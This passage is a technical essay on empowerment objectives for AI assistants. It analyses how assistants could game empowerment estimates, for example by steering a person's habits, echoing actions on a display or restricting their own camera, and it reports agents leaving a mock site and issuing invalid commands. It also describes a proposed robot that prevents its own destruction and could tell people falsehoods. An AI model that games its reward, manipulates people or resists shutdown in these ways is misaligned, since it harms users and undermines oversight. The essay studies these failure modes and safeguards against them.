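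Now suppose someone rewires the interface so that each goal produces the outcome meant for the other. The person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. Goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the rewiring can still work out the goal in nine cases out of ten. Empowerment does not change either, because swapping two buttons does not affect how reliably someone can choose between two outcomes.

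In this simple case the person might notice the swap and press the other button, so the empowerment score is not exactly wrong. A commenter on Cannell's essay had described a version in which the person could not adjust like this. An AI could put someone in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. That person's choices would determine everything, but the person could not know which choice led to which outcome. As with the cryptocurrency, the exact measure counts control that people could use only if they had knowledge they cannot have.

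Swapping skill labels is harmless when an agent learns skills for itself, because a skill code means only what the agent does with it. It becomes a problem when the goals are someone else's.

### How often the measures agree

These counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, with random probabilities for each outcome given each action. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and they always took the action most likely to produce it. The environments were small enough for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate empowerment almost exactly.

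The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. Two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. Many of the disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation had higher empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment.

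For an assistant, the person's chance of success matters more than how much an observer would learn (goal revelation). Rankings of states by chance of success and by empowerment had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.58, which means they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. This is a good result for a measure that ignores goals, but empowerment's average correlation with goal revelation was higher, at 0.75.

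However, the set-up favoured agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so useless control was impossible, and no interface was scrambled. Agreement could be much lower in a world with many controllable but irrelevant features. In a separate set of runs, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the worlds grew, from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

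### Which part of the claim survives

Cannell's claim holds up best as a statement about what people need. Nobody can reliably reach many different goals without a fair amount of empowerment, and the inequality of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues gives the highest chance of success that a given amount allows. With four equally likely goals and an empowerment of 1 bit, a person's average chance of success is at most about 81%. With half a bit it is at most about 65%, and with none it is at most 25%, which is no better than chance. A very low value from an exact measurement therefore reliably indicates that someone has lost the ability to pursue most of their goals.

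The claim also holds, in a weaker form, for an agent that knows nothing about its future task. The theorem of Ji and colleagues guarantees that high empowerment has some value in a world with finitely many states where every difference between outcomes is equally likely to matter. The small worlds that Cannell cites as evidence mostly come close to these conditions, because an agent in a grid controls little except its position and what it carries.

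Even an exact measure of empowerment would not, in general, remain a good proxy under heavy optimisation. Selecting for high empowerment also selects for useless control, much as selecting for a high estimate also selects for error. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 states, and the empowerment of each is the sum of useful and useless control. If the two vary independently and are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6 bits respectively, the state with the highest empowerment is about 2.2 bits above average, but only about 0.4 bits of that is useful.

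A perfect estimator would compute that total correctly and would also assign the switchboard 9 bits, because the person really can produce 512 different histories with it. More data or a better critic would only confirm the figure. To score the unlocked doors higher, the designer has to specify which outcomes count, and the definition of empowerment provides no way to decide that.

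## What changes when the empowerment is a human's?

When the empowerment is a human's, an assistant can raise the estimate by changing the person's behaviour as well as the world. When an agent learns its own skills, the training program chooses the skill codes, so the designer knows exactly how often each one occurs. A person's actions instead come from habits and goals that nobody sets. The designer therefore also has to estimate the variety of those actions, H(A) in the formula I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S), and the assistant can influence it.

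### From spread to influence

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) were the first to test the idea with real users, in *AvE*. They added the human's estimated empowerment, weighted by a coefficient, to the assistant's ordinary reward. Existing estimators were too slow for training alongside a person, so they simulated random actions from the current state and used the variance of the final states as a proxy.

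Du and colleagues first tried it in a small grid, where a simulated person had to reach a goal that the assistant could not see. Only the assistant could move the blocks in the way. When blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, an assistant that tried to infer the goal from among all the cells succeeded in 50% of trials and failed when it put a block on the goal. An assistant that maximised empowerment, calculated by counting reachable states, succeeded every time. An assistant using the variance proxy took more steps and failed once in 100 trials when the person started in a corner. Du and colleagues explain that an inaccurate measure can occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal.

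Variance is a rough proxy because both control and chance can spread outcomes out:

variance of outcomes = variance due to the choice of action + average variance that remains once the action is fixed

The proxy measures the total variance in final position, which includes variance from noise as well as from the pilot's control. Suppose random thruster settings give a spacecraft's final position a variance of 4 in calm air. In gusts that overpower the thrusters, control might contribute 1 and the wind 9, for a total of 10. The proxy would then score the gusts higher, although the pilot can do less in them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes equal noise everywhere.

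In the user study, 20 people steered a simulated lunar lander with a copilot that could override them but could not see the landing site. The empowerment bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. It was calculated from ten random flights simulated from the lander's current state, so it measured how freely the craft could move, not whether the pilot's commands took effect. A copilot could ignore the pilot and still receive the whole bonus. That helps explain why too large a coefficient on the bonus led to the overriding and hovering that a commenter raised as an objection to Cannell's proposal. A measure of the pilot's own influence would have penalised the overriding.

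Four years later, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* measured such influence directly. The assistant's reward is the difference between two learned scores, which estimates the effective empowerment of the person's current action. In a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook earned 91 points with this assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with one that used the variance method.

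Unlike channel capacity, a measure of people's actual behaviour gives no credit for a board of useless switches that the person never touches, so the assistant has no reason to lock the doors in favour of the switches. But the score now depends on the person's habits, which the assistant can change.

The paper also proves that the square root of the effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward, where β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some reward, provided that the measure extends far enough into the future, every state is reachable and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

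The proof also shows that, in the very long run, a person's present action helps predict the future only because it is evidence of their goal. For example, someone who picks up a mug will probably end up in the kitchen, but picking up the mug doesn't cause them to go there. If the assistant can't see the goal, a measure based on observed behaviour counts this correlation as influence.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

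*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies effective empowerment to a coding assistant. The assistant suggests the next stretch of a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. Ideally, the assistant would write whatever is predictable and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The programmer's influence at a given point is the information that their next token (a word or piece of a word) carries about the future text:

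I(next token; future | text so far) = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | future, text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

Calculating the left side would require a model of how the rest of the program depends on each token. The upper bound on the right requires only the probability of the next token, which any language model can supply. An upper bound is also safer for this purpose, because if the next token is almost certain, the programmer has almost no influence at that point and loses little if the assistant writes it. An assistant that tried to maximise the left side would need a lower bound instead.

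How loose the bound is depends on what counts as the future. If the future is the finished program, it contains the token unless someone deletes it. When the token remains, the second entropy is zero and the bound is exact, so even a perfect estimate would count the choice of a variable's name, which is useless control.

The training method, called Empower, uses no reward. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and finds the longest continuation that a language model considers likely enough:

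i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Here π̂ is the probability the model gives to the program's actual text, and η is a threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the assistant to write those i* tokens.

Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30. The first three have a joint probability of 0.90, or 0.15 bits, while all four have a joint probability of 0.27, or 1.88 bits. With η = 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

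Language models stand in for the human throughout this procedure. Gemma-3-27B wrote the 4,138 training programs as attempts at problems from a programming contest site. The assistant model, before training, estimates how predictable the programs are. It is not given the problem statement, so its predictions should be uncertain where a choice depends on the programmer's aim.

### Simulated and real programmers

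Gemma-3-27B also played the programmer in the main simulation, which used 554 contest problems. With a small Llama assistant trained with Empower, it solved more than twice as many problems as with the best alternative. The match between the training programs and the simulated programmer may have helped, but Empower also had the highest success rate when Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer.

The researchers then asked 18 people to work on a coding problem with two assistants in turn, without knowing which was which. One was the trained assistant, and the other was an untrained version of the same model that could write up to 20 tokens at a time.

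| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The figures favour Empower less clearly than they seem to. Participants accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21 from the untrained model. Empower's suggestions were also half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, participants deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the untrained model. Participants evidently liked an assistant that offered less. But the study didn't include another assistant with equally short suggestions, so we can't tell whether Empower's choice of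 stopping points mattered.

The threshold η also changed between the two experiments. Participants in a pilot study tended to prefer η = 4, so the real users got an assistant that had learned to write continuations with a probability as low as 6%, whereas the minimum in the simulation was 80%. The theory doesn't specify η, so the pilot users' preference in effect determined how much of the program the assistant would write.

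Neither experiment gave the assistant much opportunity to exploit the estimate. The assistant only imitates a fixed selection of text, so it gets no reward for finding places where the estimate is wrong. It would be rewarded for finding them if it were trained by reinforcement learning on the same score.

### Raising the score through the person

Assistants trained with reinforcement learning could exploit a model of the human in several ways. None of the experiments above found an assistant doing this with a real person, and most of what follows is an argument from the formulas.

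The estimate is simplest to exploit when the assistant's model of the human is out of date. Suppose a person leaves a room by the left or right door equally often, and the doors lead to different places. Each choice then carries 1 bit of information. If an assistant always holds the left door open, the person may start to go left 95% of the time, which reduces the true value to 0.29 bits. But if the reward still compares each outcome with the old half-and-half pattern, the estimate stays at 1 bit, and the assistant has steered the person without lowering its score.

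Further training on the person's new behaviour would correct this error, so it is most dangerous when the human model is fixed. The problem is still hypothetical, and it can't show up in tests with a simulated person whose habits never change, like the cook in Overcooked.

An assistant could also raise someone's effective empowerment by making them act more variably. A driver who always takes the same road home has an effective empowerment of zero, even if four routes are open. If a navigation app recommends one of the four at random each day and the driver follows it, the driver's turns now determine the route. An observer who can't see the recommendation would therefore credit the driver with 2 bits of empowerment, even though the app chooses the route.

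If the recommendation counts as part of the state, the value drops back to zero. Both scores in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* take the robot's current action as an input, so they would account for advice given at that moment but miss earlier advice that has left no trace in the state. This kind of exploitation, too, has only been argued to be possible, at least with humans.

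The agent could also echo the person's actions in a feature that the critic can read easily. For example, a kitchen robot could show on a display which of eight buttons the person last pressed. Even a critic that is poor at inferring the results of cooking from camera images could read the display perfectly. This would contribute 3 bits to the empowerment estimate if the person used all eight buttons equally often. The person's control over the display is real, so a more accurate critic would still reward it.

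A milder, related behaviour has appeared in simulation. In a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* explains this as a way to increase the impact of the cook's actions. The pair scored 8.4 points, compared with about 6 for the alternatives, so following the cook's lead did no obvious harm. But the same reward could lead the assistant to follow the cook into a mistake. The paper also warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might hack its reward. For instance, a robot could point its camera only at whatever the person is moving.

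Finally, an overconfident human model may lead the assistant to take over a real decision. Suppose programmers are equally likely to sort a list in ascending or descending order, but the language model gives ascending order a probability of 95%. At that point, programs that sort in ascending order score 0.07 bits and the others score 4.32 bits. The average is 2.2 bits, which is still above the true value of 1 bit because a wrong model can only raise the average.

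However, Empower applies its threshold to each program separately. At this point it would train the assistant to write the ascending sort in half the cases, stop in the other half, and never write the descending sort. An assistant rewarded for completing predictable text would learn to write the ascending sort every time. And if the training programs come from a language model that nearly always sorts in ascending order, even the average will be too low.

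In the user study, people accepted text that they then had to delete. The published figures don't show whether any of that text involved a real decision, so this way of exploiting the estimate also hasn't been observed.

### Estimates and success in language-model agents

The closest observed parallels come from studies in which researchers estimated an agent's own empowerment. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) asked whether such an estimate could serve as a general measure of ability. Their method, EELMA, turns an agent's observations and actions into vectors and estimates effective empowerment as the difference between two scores trained with InfoNCE. The reward in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has a similar form. EELMA works from records of what agents did and does not train them.

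In two text games (a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle), the correct values could be calculated directly, and EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. Song and colleagues then tested four models on each of four sites in WebArena, a set of mock websites on which agents carry out everyday tasks. Their measure of success gave less credit to slower solutions. On three sites, the correlation between estimated empowerment and success was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

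Task completion and estimated empowerment can rank models differently. On the mock Reddit site, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks, more than GPT-4o (14%) or GPT-4o-mini (5%). Yet it had the lowest estimated empowerment, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Its solutions took more steps than GPT-4o's, so the estimate may partly reflect efficiency.

Two of the exceptions resemble exploits that an assistant might find. In one, Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had a fairly high empowerment estimate. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the mock site, often for the real Reddit, where it visited many pages unrelated to its task. Song and colleagues describe this control as genuine but irrelevant to the task.

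The other case arose in a test of customer-service agents. In the airline tasks, larger models had higher estimates and succeeded more often. In the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, smaller models had the higher estimates. They invented many different invalid commands, and the system returned correspondingly varied error messages. The estimates rose because the estimator could detect the variety in the agents' behaviour through these messages. None of the agents had been trained on the estimate.

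Song and colleagues also found the estimate promising as an alarm. In one set-up, an agent had to find a password before it could use an administrator's panel. The estimate averaged 0.21 bits for entering a valid password and −0.15 bits for entering an invalid one. The true value for an action can't be negative, so the estimate is sometimes wrong by at least 0.15 bits, which is about as large as many of the differences between models.

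### Why a good correlation does not settle the matter

Empowerment and success may be correlated in agents not trained on the estimate because capable agents tend to have both. Training on the estimate rewards any behaviour that raises it, whether or not that behaviour reflects capability. An agent can therefore learn to raise the estimate without succeeding, even if such cases were too rare to have much effect on the original correlation.

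Suppose 99 agents rank in the same order by estimated empowerment and by success. A hundredth agent sends varied invalid commands all day, which gives it the highest estimate and the lowest success. The rank correlation across all 100 is still 0.94, but choosing the agent with the highest estimate means choosing the worst one. A comparison of four models is unlikely to include such an agent, whereas reinforcement learning tries many behaviours and repeats those that score best.

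Errors in EELMA's two scores might cancel out for ordinary agents, but a policy trained to maximise the estimate could learn to seek out actions where the errors inflate it. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage metric gaming, and they recommend using it alongside measures of task success.

### Counting attainable goals

A more radical option is to give up mutual information. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals that the person could attain. Their robot does not try to learn what the person actually wants. It needs a set of possible goals and a model that predicts how the person would behave in pursuit of each one. From these it calculates C_g, the probability that the person attains goal g, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

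power = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, with ζ > 1

Two goals that the person can attain at once and with certainty are worth 1 bit. The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliable options. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham suggest, four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits.

The robot adds up power over time and across people, giving the most weight to those who have the least. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows the need for such a rule. An assistant trained to empower one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions.

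Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences mathematically in simple situations and report no experiments. Because their metric allows for human error, the robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys an irreversible command. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and the discount for delay is 1% per step, it asks once. The robot also makes binding promises about its own behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to do either. Under most of the conditions they consider, their robot would let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help.

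### What the model of the person leaves exposed

Every value of C_g comes from the human model, so a flaw in the model affects every score. Heitzig and Potham's own analysis of menus can show how much. Suppose a person faces k options and picks the intended one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. More options allow more goals but also cause more mistakes, and the metric is highest at

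k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For a person with β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options. The person gets what they want 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. If the robot's model wrongly sets β to 5, the robot offers 147 options and predicts 5.2 bits, but the person picks the intended option only 12% of the time and has 1.1 bits. The error raises the robot's estimate but more than halves the person's power, because the robot chose a menu for someone who makes fewer mistakes.

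The metric's ability to detect a scrambled interface also depends on what the model assumes about the person. If the model assumes the person doesn't know about the change, every C_g falls and so does the score. If it assumes the person will work out the new arrangement, the score hardly changes.

Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one possible goal. If each state counts as a separate goal, a board of useless switches again offers more power than a few useful doors, so the designer still has to choose goals that people might care about.

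Heitzig and Potham foresee part of the problem, warning that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world and of human behaviour, and so lead to "wishful thinking". As a partial hedge, their robot favours actions with higher estimates but does not always take the highest. They also acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help those people reach their goals. For example, if people will pay into a shared fund only when they expect others to pay, the robot could tell each of them that everyone else already has. One remedy they mention is to penalise any gap between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and the model's predictions.

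People can inspect an explicit model and compare its predictions with what the person does. But this comparison can miss errors that the robot's own actions keep in place. Suppose the model predicts that a person would never try the stairs, whatever their goal. Clearing the stairs would add nothing to the estimate, so the robot leaves them blocked. The person then never uses the stairs, so every new observation agrees with the model.

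## Which changes to the estimator or the training reduce exploitation?

Most known safeguards target estimator exploitation. Two of them, restricting which variables count towards the estimate and adding noise to the decoder's inputs, also target useless control, but both depend on a designer's judgement about which outcomes matter. A few other common measures correct estimates that are too low or help the agent explore, but address neither problem.

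| Measure | Estimator exploitation | Useless control |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the variables | Reduces it somewhat | Removes it outside the chosen variables |
| Adding noise to states | Reduces it somewhat | Removes it for small differences |
| Simple form of decoder | Reduces it | Reduces it in some cases |
| Clipping critic scores | Steadies the estimate but can raise it | No effect |
| Bounding the critic | Caps it | No effect |
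| Refitting on recent data | Little effect | No effect |
| Normalising the reward | Removes one source | No effect |
| Staying close to known behaviour | Reduces it | No effect |
| Fading out the bonus | Limits how long it pays | Limits how long it pays |
| Penalising disagreement | Should reduce it | No effect |
| Rewarding disagreement | May increase it at first | No effect |

Evidence for each measure on its own is limited. Ji and colleagues built the first three into SEE, along with recent data and normalisation, but separately tested only the form of the decoder and the normalisation.

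### Restricting the variables

A designer can restrict the critic to some features of the state, so that the agent gets no reward for controlling anything else. In Craftax-Classic, the agent observes 1,345 numbers, but SEE's critic receives only the 12 that describe the inventory. The estimate is still a lower bound on full empowerment, because the whole outcome contains at least as much information about the skill as any part of it.

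This measure would fix the example of the hallway with four useful doors and seven useless switches. If the critic receives only the person's final location, locking the doors gives 0 bits because the person can only be in the hallway. Unlocking them gives up to 2.32 bits because the person can end up in any of five places.

The choice of input variables for the critic seems to affect behaviour strongly. Ant and AntSoccer differ only in the critic's inputs and the starting positions, yet the robot went to the centre in Ant and to the ball in AntSoccer. A critic with fewer inputs also has less incidental detail to memorise.

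To choose the variables, the designer must know which outcomes matter. If the designer leaves out something important, the agent has no reason to preserve control over it. The agent can also still be rewarded for useless control over the chosen variables. For example, a critic that takes the inventory as input treats the difference between three and four pieces of wood as equal to the difference between having no pickaxe and having one.

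### Adding noise

Adding noise to the states used to train the critic reduces the influence of small differences between them. In the robot tasks, SEE adds fresh random noise to every feature each time its critic trains on a pair of states. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in Ant and AntSoccer and 0.01 in BuilderBench. The policies and value networks still receive the exact states.

If two equally likely skills leave one feature at values 0.01 apart, a decoder trained on end states with noise of 0.05 can hardly tell the skills apart, so it gives the noise-free end states a score of only about 0.01 bits. The score rises to 0.82 bits when the values are 0.1 apart, and to almost the full 1 bit when they are 0.2 apart.

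However, small differences add up across features. If the two skills differ by 0.01 in all 42 of Ant's features, the decoder can combine the evidence, and the score rises to 0.48 bits. A robot could still earn a substantial reward for slight changes of posture. This may partly explain why noise alone was not enough in Ant, where the variant with conditional information barely moved despite the same noise.

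Noise also makes memorisation harder, because details smaller than the noise look different at every update. It helps little with large random details, such as a flickering screen. Ji and colleagues call noise critical for continuous environments, but they don't report a run without it. The designer must also choose how much noise to add, and too much would hide fine control that matters, such as turning a key in a lock.

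Garg and colleagues add noise to the actions instead. If their 50 skills each followed a fixed path, the information would reach its maximum of about 5.6 bits as soon as no two paths shared a state, however close the paths were. The noise makes nearby paths overlap. But the estimate hardly changed when they varied the noise from 0.0001 to 0.1, which is surprising if the noise determines which skills count as distinct. Their model also represents each skill's future as a cloud of fixed width on a learned map, and this may be the main thing that determines which skills count as distinct.

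### A simpler decoder

SEE's usual critic scores a skill by the movement across its learned map, while the more flexible pair decoder scores the two states jointly:

map form: z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s)) / 0.1

pair form: z · g(s, s₊) / 0.1

With 1,000 states, the map form learns 1,000 positions, while the pair form could learn a separate answer for each of a million pairs. The map form can therefore fit fewer chance patterns, which may be why it led to better behaviour in Ant despite its lower estimates.

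The map form can also underestimate real control. Suppose four rooms form a ring, and an agent has one skill that moves it one room clockwise and another that moves it one room anticlockwise. An observer can always tell which skill the agent used, so the true information is 1 bit from every room. But four clockwise moves return the agent to its starting room, so the map form's raw scores for those moves must add up to zero. The normaliser can only lower these scores, so the average estimate over the four rooms can't exceed zero.

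Skills such as "go to the north room" would still score well, so the map form favours skills that lead to distinct places. This probably helps against some kinds of useless control.

It does not rule out memorisation. If an immobile robot's noisy camera produces a unique image at the end of each trial, the network can still place each image in the direction of the skill that happened to precede it.

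### Clipping scores and bounding the critic

Song and Ermon proposed SMILE, a version of the Donsker–Varadhan estimator that limits the influence of rare shuffled pairs:

estimate = average of f over real pairs − log ( average of clip(e^f, e^−τ, e^τ) over shuffled pairs )

The clip function replaces any value outside the range from e^−τ to e^τ with the nearer limit. A smaller τ makes the estimate steadier but can make it less accurate.

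In the earlier example, the agent has 1,024 skills, and its critic scores matching pairs at 10 bits and all others at −10 bits. The true information is 10 bits. The table shows the estimate when a batch of 100 shuffled pairs contains no match, when it contains one, and when the average covers all possible pairs.

| Clipping limit τ (nats) | No match (bits) | One match (bits) | All pairs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
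| None | 20.0 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

With τ = 1, the estimate barely varies between batches but is always about 1.4 bits too high. A steady error can be worse for a policy than an erratic one because it does not average out over training. This error depends on the critic's scores in each state; it would do no harm if it were the same in every state.

SMILE is not a lower bound when τ is finite, although *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* writes it as one. If a critic adds 100 to all its scores, the first term rises by 100 while the second can't exceed τ. A critic trained to maximise the clipped formula could therefore raise the estimate without limit, even for unrelated variables. Song and Ermon avoid this by training the critic to tell real pairs from shuffled ones and using the clipped formula only to compute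 the estimate.

*DEMI* (Liao, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on 20-dimensional Gaussian data. When the true information was 5 nats, the clipped estimates were within 0.2 nats of it, while the unclipped estimate was 0.7 nats too low. At 30 nats, the estimate was too high by 15.8 nats without clipping, 18.4 with τ = 5 and 12.4 with τ = 1. These are averages, and the results varied too much between datasets to rank the three reliably.

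The overestimate at 30 nats grew with longer training, even when Liao and colleagues drew new samples at every step, so memorisation of a fixed dataset can't explain it. Most empowerment estimates are much closer to 5 nats than to 30, so clipping may work well in practice. But these tests didn't include a policy that searches for states where the estimate is too high.

A safer option is to limit the critic itself, so that every score lies between −τ and τ. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality holds for any critic, so the estimate is still a lower bound when its averages are exact. On a finite batch, the estimate can't exceed 2τ, which it reaches if every real pair scores τ and every shuffled pair scores −τ. With τ = 5, the estimate is at most 10 nats, even if the critic has memorised all the data. The drawback is that the estimator can't measure any control beyond that limit. *Neural Mutual Information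 Estimation for Channel Coding* (2020) combines a bounded critic with a different formula for the second term, and describes the result as a strict lower bound that is somewhat difficult to tune.

### Refitting on recent data

An outdated decoder underestimates new skills, which rewards an agent for repeating old ones. In Ant, SEE's critic therefore trains only on the latest 3,334 episodes (about 1.3 million steps), while the policies train on the latest 10 million steps of a 500-million-step run.

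This mainly corrects estimates that are too low. A smaller store of data could even encourage memorisation, but SEE limits repetition by drawing only one training example per new step for the critic, compared with four for the policies. Ji and colleagues did not test the size of the store separately.

Stored rewards can also become outdated. If the algorithm saves a high score that an early critic wrongly gave a state, the policy keeps learning from that score even after the critic improves. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) avoids this by recalculating the reward with the current networks each time the algorithm reuses old experience. This made it practical to reuse old data, so a simulated robot needed much less experience to learn to lift a sphere.

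Giving the decoder the policy's parameters, as Levy and colleagues do, goes further but takes more computation. Their method needs a separate decoder and value network for each of the skill policy's parameters, which can number in the thousands. It also assumes that the agent has a model of how its environment works. They used only small environments, partly because of the computation required.

### Normalising the reward

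Subtracting the normaliser stops a policy from raising its score just by moving further across the learned map. SEE's reward includes the full normaliser only in the last 20% of training, so earlier estimates should not count as lower bounds on empowerment.

Leaving out the normaliser gave the most achievements in Craftax-Classic, so someone who only wants a capable agent might still do so. The normaliser is needed, though, to know how much control the agent has.

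In the robot tasks, Ji and colleagues found little difference between using the normaliser throughout, phasing it in and leaving it out. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that their four-legged robot failed to discover skills when they included it. The results might differ because SEE's critic compares states much further apart in time and its skills start from more varied places, but neither group tested this.

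### Staying close to known behaviour

When an agent learns from recordings, it can't check what an unfamiliar action would do. A network might wrongly predict that 50 unfamiliar actions lead to 50 different places, and a policy trained to maximise the estimate would choose them. Garg and colleagues discourage this with a penalty:

penalty = (α/2) × (distance between the recorded action and the skill's average action)²

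The penalty makes the estimate more reliable by keeping the skills close to behaviour in the recordings, but the estimate then misses any control that the recordings do not show. On recordings that mostly showed a robot dribbling a ball, the estimate stayed roughly constant for α between 0.0003 and 0.003 and collapsed at 0.01. More varied recordings allowed a wider range. Garg and colleagues say that too small a penalty also causes problems, and that good values generally span about a factor of ten.

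The penalty does not distinguish useful from useless control. If the recordings show a robot flipping useless switches in many different orders, skills that flip those switches in different orders can still score highly.

### Fading out the bonus

Garg and colleagues' exploration bonus also limits how the agent can use the estimate. The estimator is frozen, so the agent cannot change it through its own behaviour. Another network learns to predict, from a single state and action, the highest estimated empowerment in the episode. The agent maximises the sum of its goal score, this prediction multiplied by a weight, and a term that encourages varied actions.

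The design removes the incentive to stay in a high-estimate state. Suppose an agent can spend 1,000 steps in a state with an estimate of 4 bits, or spend one step there and the other 999 in states with estimates of 2 bits. Rewarding the estimate at every step would give the agent 4,000 for staying and 2,002 for passing through. The highest estimate is 4 bits either way, so the agent loses no reward by moving on towards its goal.

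But taking the highest estimate also favours overestimates, just as choosing the best of 1,000 states does. A single badly overestimated state can raise the bonus for every step of an episode that passes through it.

Fading the bonus to zero by the midpoint of training limits the damage, because the agent then has half its training left to unlearn any detour that does not help it reach its goals. Garg and colleagues faded the bonus because this worked better than keeping it constant. Fading works against both faults, but only when the agent has another objective, because an agent with no goal except empowerment would have nothing left to maximise.

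### What to do when decoders disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their estimates tend to be similar for familiar states and to differ for new ones, so the size of the difference is a rough measure of how unreliable the estimate is. A designer can either penalise or reward the agent for visiting states where the estimates differ.

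Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, chose to reward it. To offset the low scores that decoders tend to give in new states, they add a bonus:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose one decoder assigns probability 1 to skill A and another assigns probability 1 to skill B. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The bonus is the difference, 1 bit. If both decoders instead assign probability 0.5 to each skill, the bonus is zero. In that case the skills probably do lead to the same state, and more data would not help the decoders tell them apart.

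Strouse and colleagues first tested this in a grid of four rooms, where an agent could learn at most 103 skills. Agents trained without the bonus learned fewer than 30 and barely left the first room. Adding the bonus roughly tripled the number of skills learned, and the best runs reached about 90. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well.

On 57 Atari games, the disagreement bonus increased the number of skills agents learned, while a standard novelty bonus did not. Strouse and colleagues calculate this number from the decoder's own scores, so estimation error could have inflated the count. But agents with the bonus also saw more of the games and scored more points when switching between skills at random, which suggests much of the gain was real.

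*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that the bonus runs out as the decoders learn. If a few skills reach a new area first, they use up the bonus there, and the remaining skills get no extra reward for following.

Penalising disagreement within the ensemble should make exploitation harder, because an agent could no longer benefit from an error that only one member makes. A common way to do this is to use the ensemble's lowest estimate. In the earlier example with 990 familiar states and 10 unfamiliar ones, all with the same true empowerment, an unfamiliar state had the highest single estimate about 99% of the time. If the agent instead ranked states by the lower of two independent estimates, an unfamiliar state would still rank first about 86% of the time. With the lowest of five, that would fall to about 21%.

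Real ensembles would do less well, because their errors are not independent. Strouse and colleagues trained all their decoders on the same data, so every member could make the same mistake about a ledge that looks like open ground. The closest thing to a penalty in these studies is Garg and colleagues' bonus, which uses the lower of two predictions, but both predictors learn from the same frozen estimator and so reproduce its errors.

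The two uses of disagreement conflict because a new state may offer a lot of control or only appear to. Avoiding such states makes an agent less likely to exploit an overestimate, but it also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct an estimate that is too low. If the agent seeks them out instead, it may receive a false reward for a while, but its visits give the decoders the data to correct the error, provided they are still learning.

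A designer could reward disagreement while the agent gathers data and penalise it afterwards, much as SEE phases in the normaliser. This would suit a simulated robot better than an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment, because to gather data, the assistant would have to put that person in situations it does not understand.

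## Would a held-out critic detect the exploitation?

A held-out critic would detect many cases of estimator exploitation if it scored new trials from the current policy, and would be most reliable against memorisation. Without new trials, it may repeat most of the training critic's error. It can't detect useless control with or without new trials, because the information it measures is real.

### Four checks that are easy to confuse

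| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training critic, scored on new trials | Memorised trials | Real control that the critic has not learned to recognise |
| Second critic, trained on separate trials | Chance patterns in the training critic's data | Errors that both networks make |
| Critic of a different type | Errors due to one formula or architecture | Errors due to inputs that both critics share |
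| External measure | Useless control | Whether the estimate was wrong |

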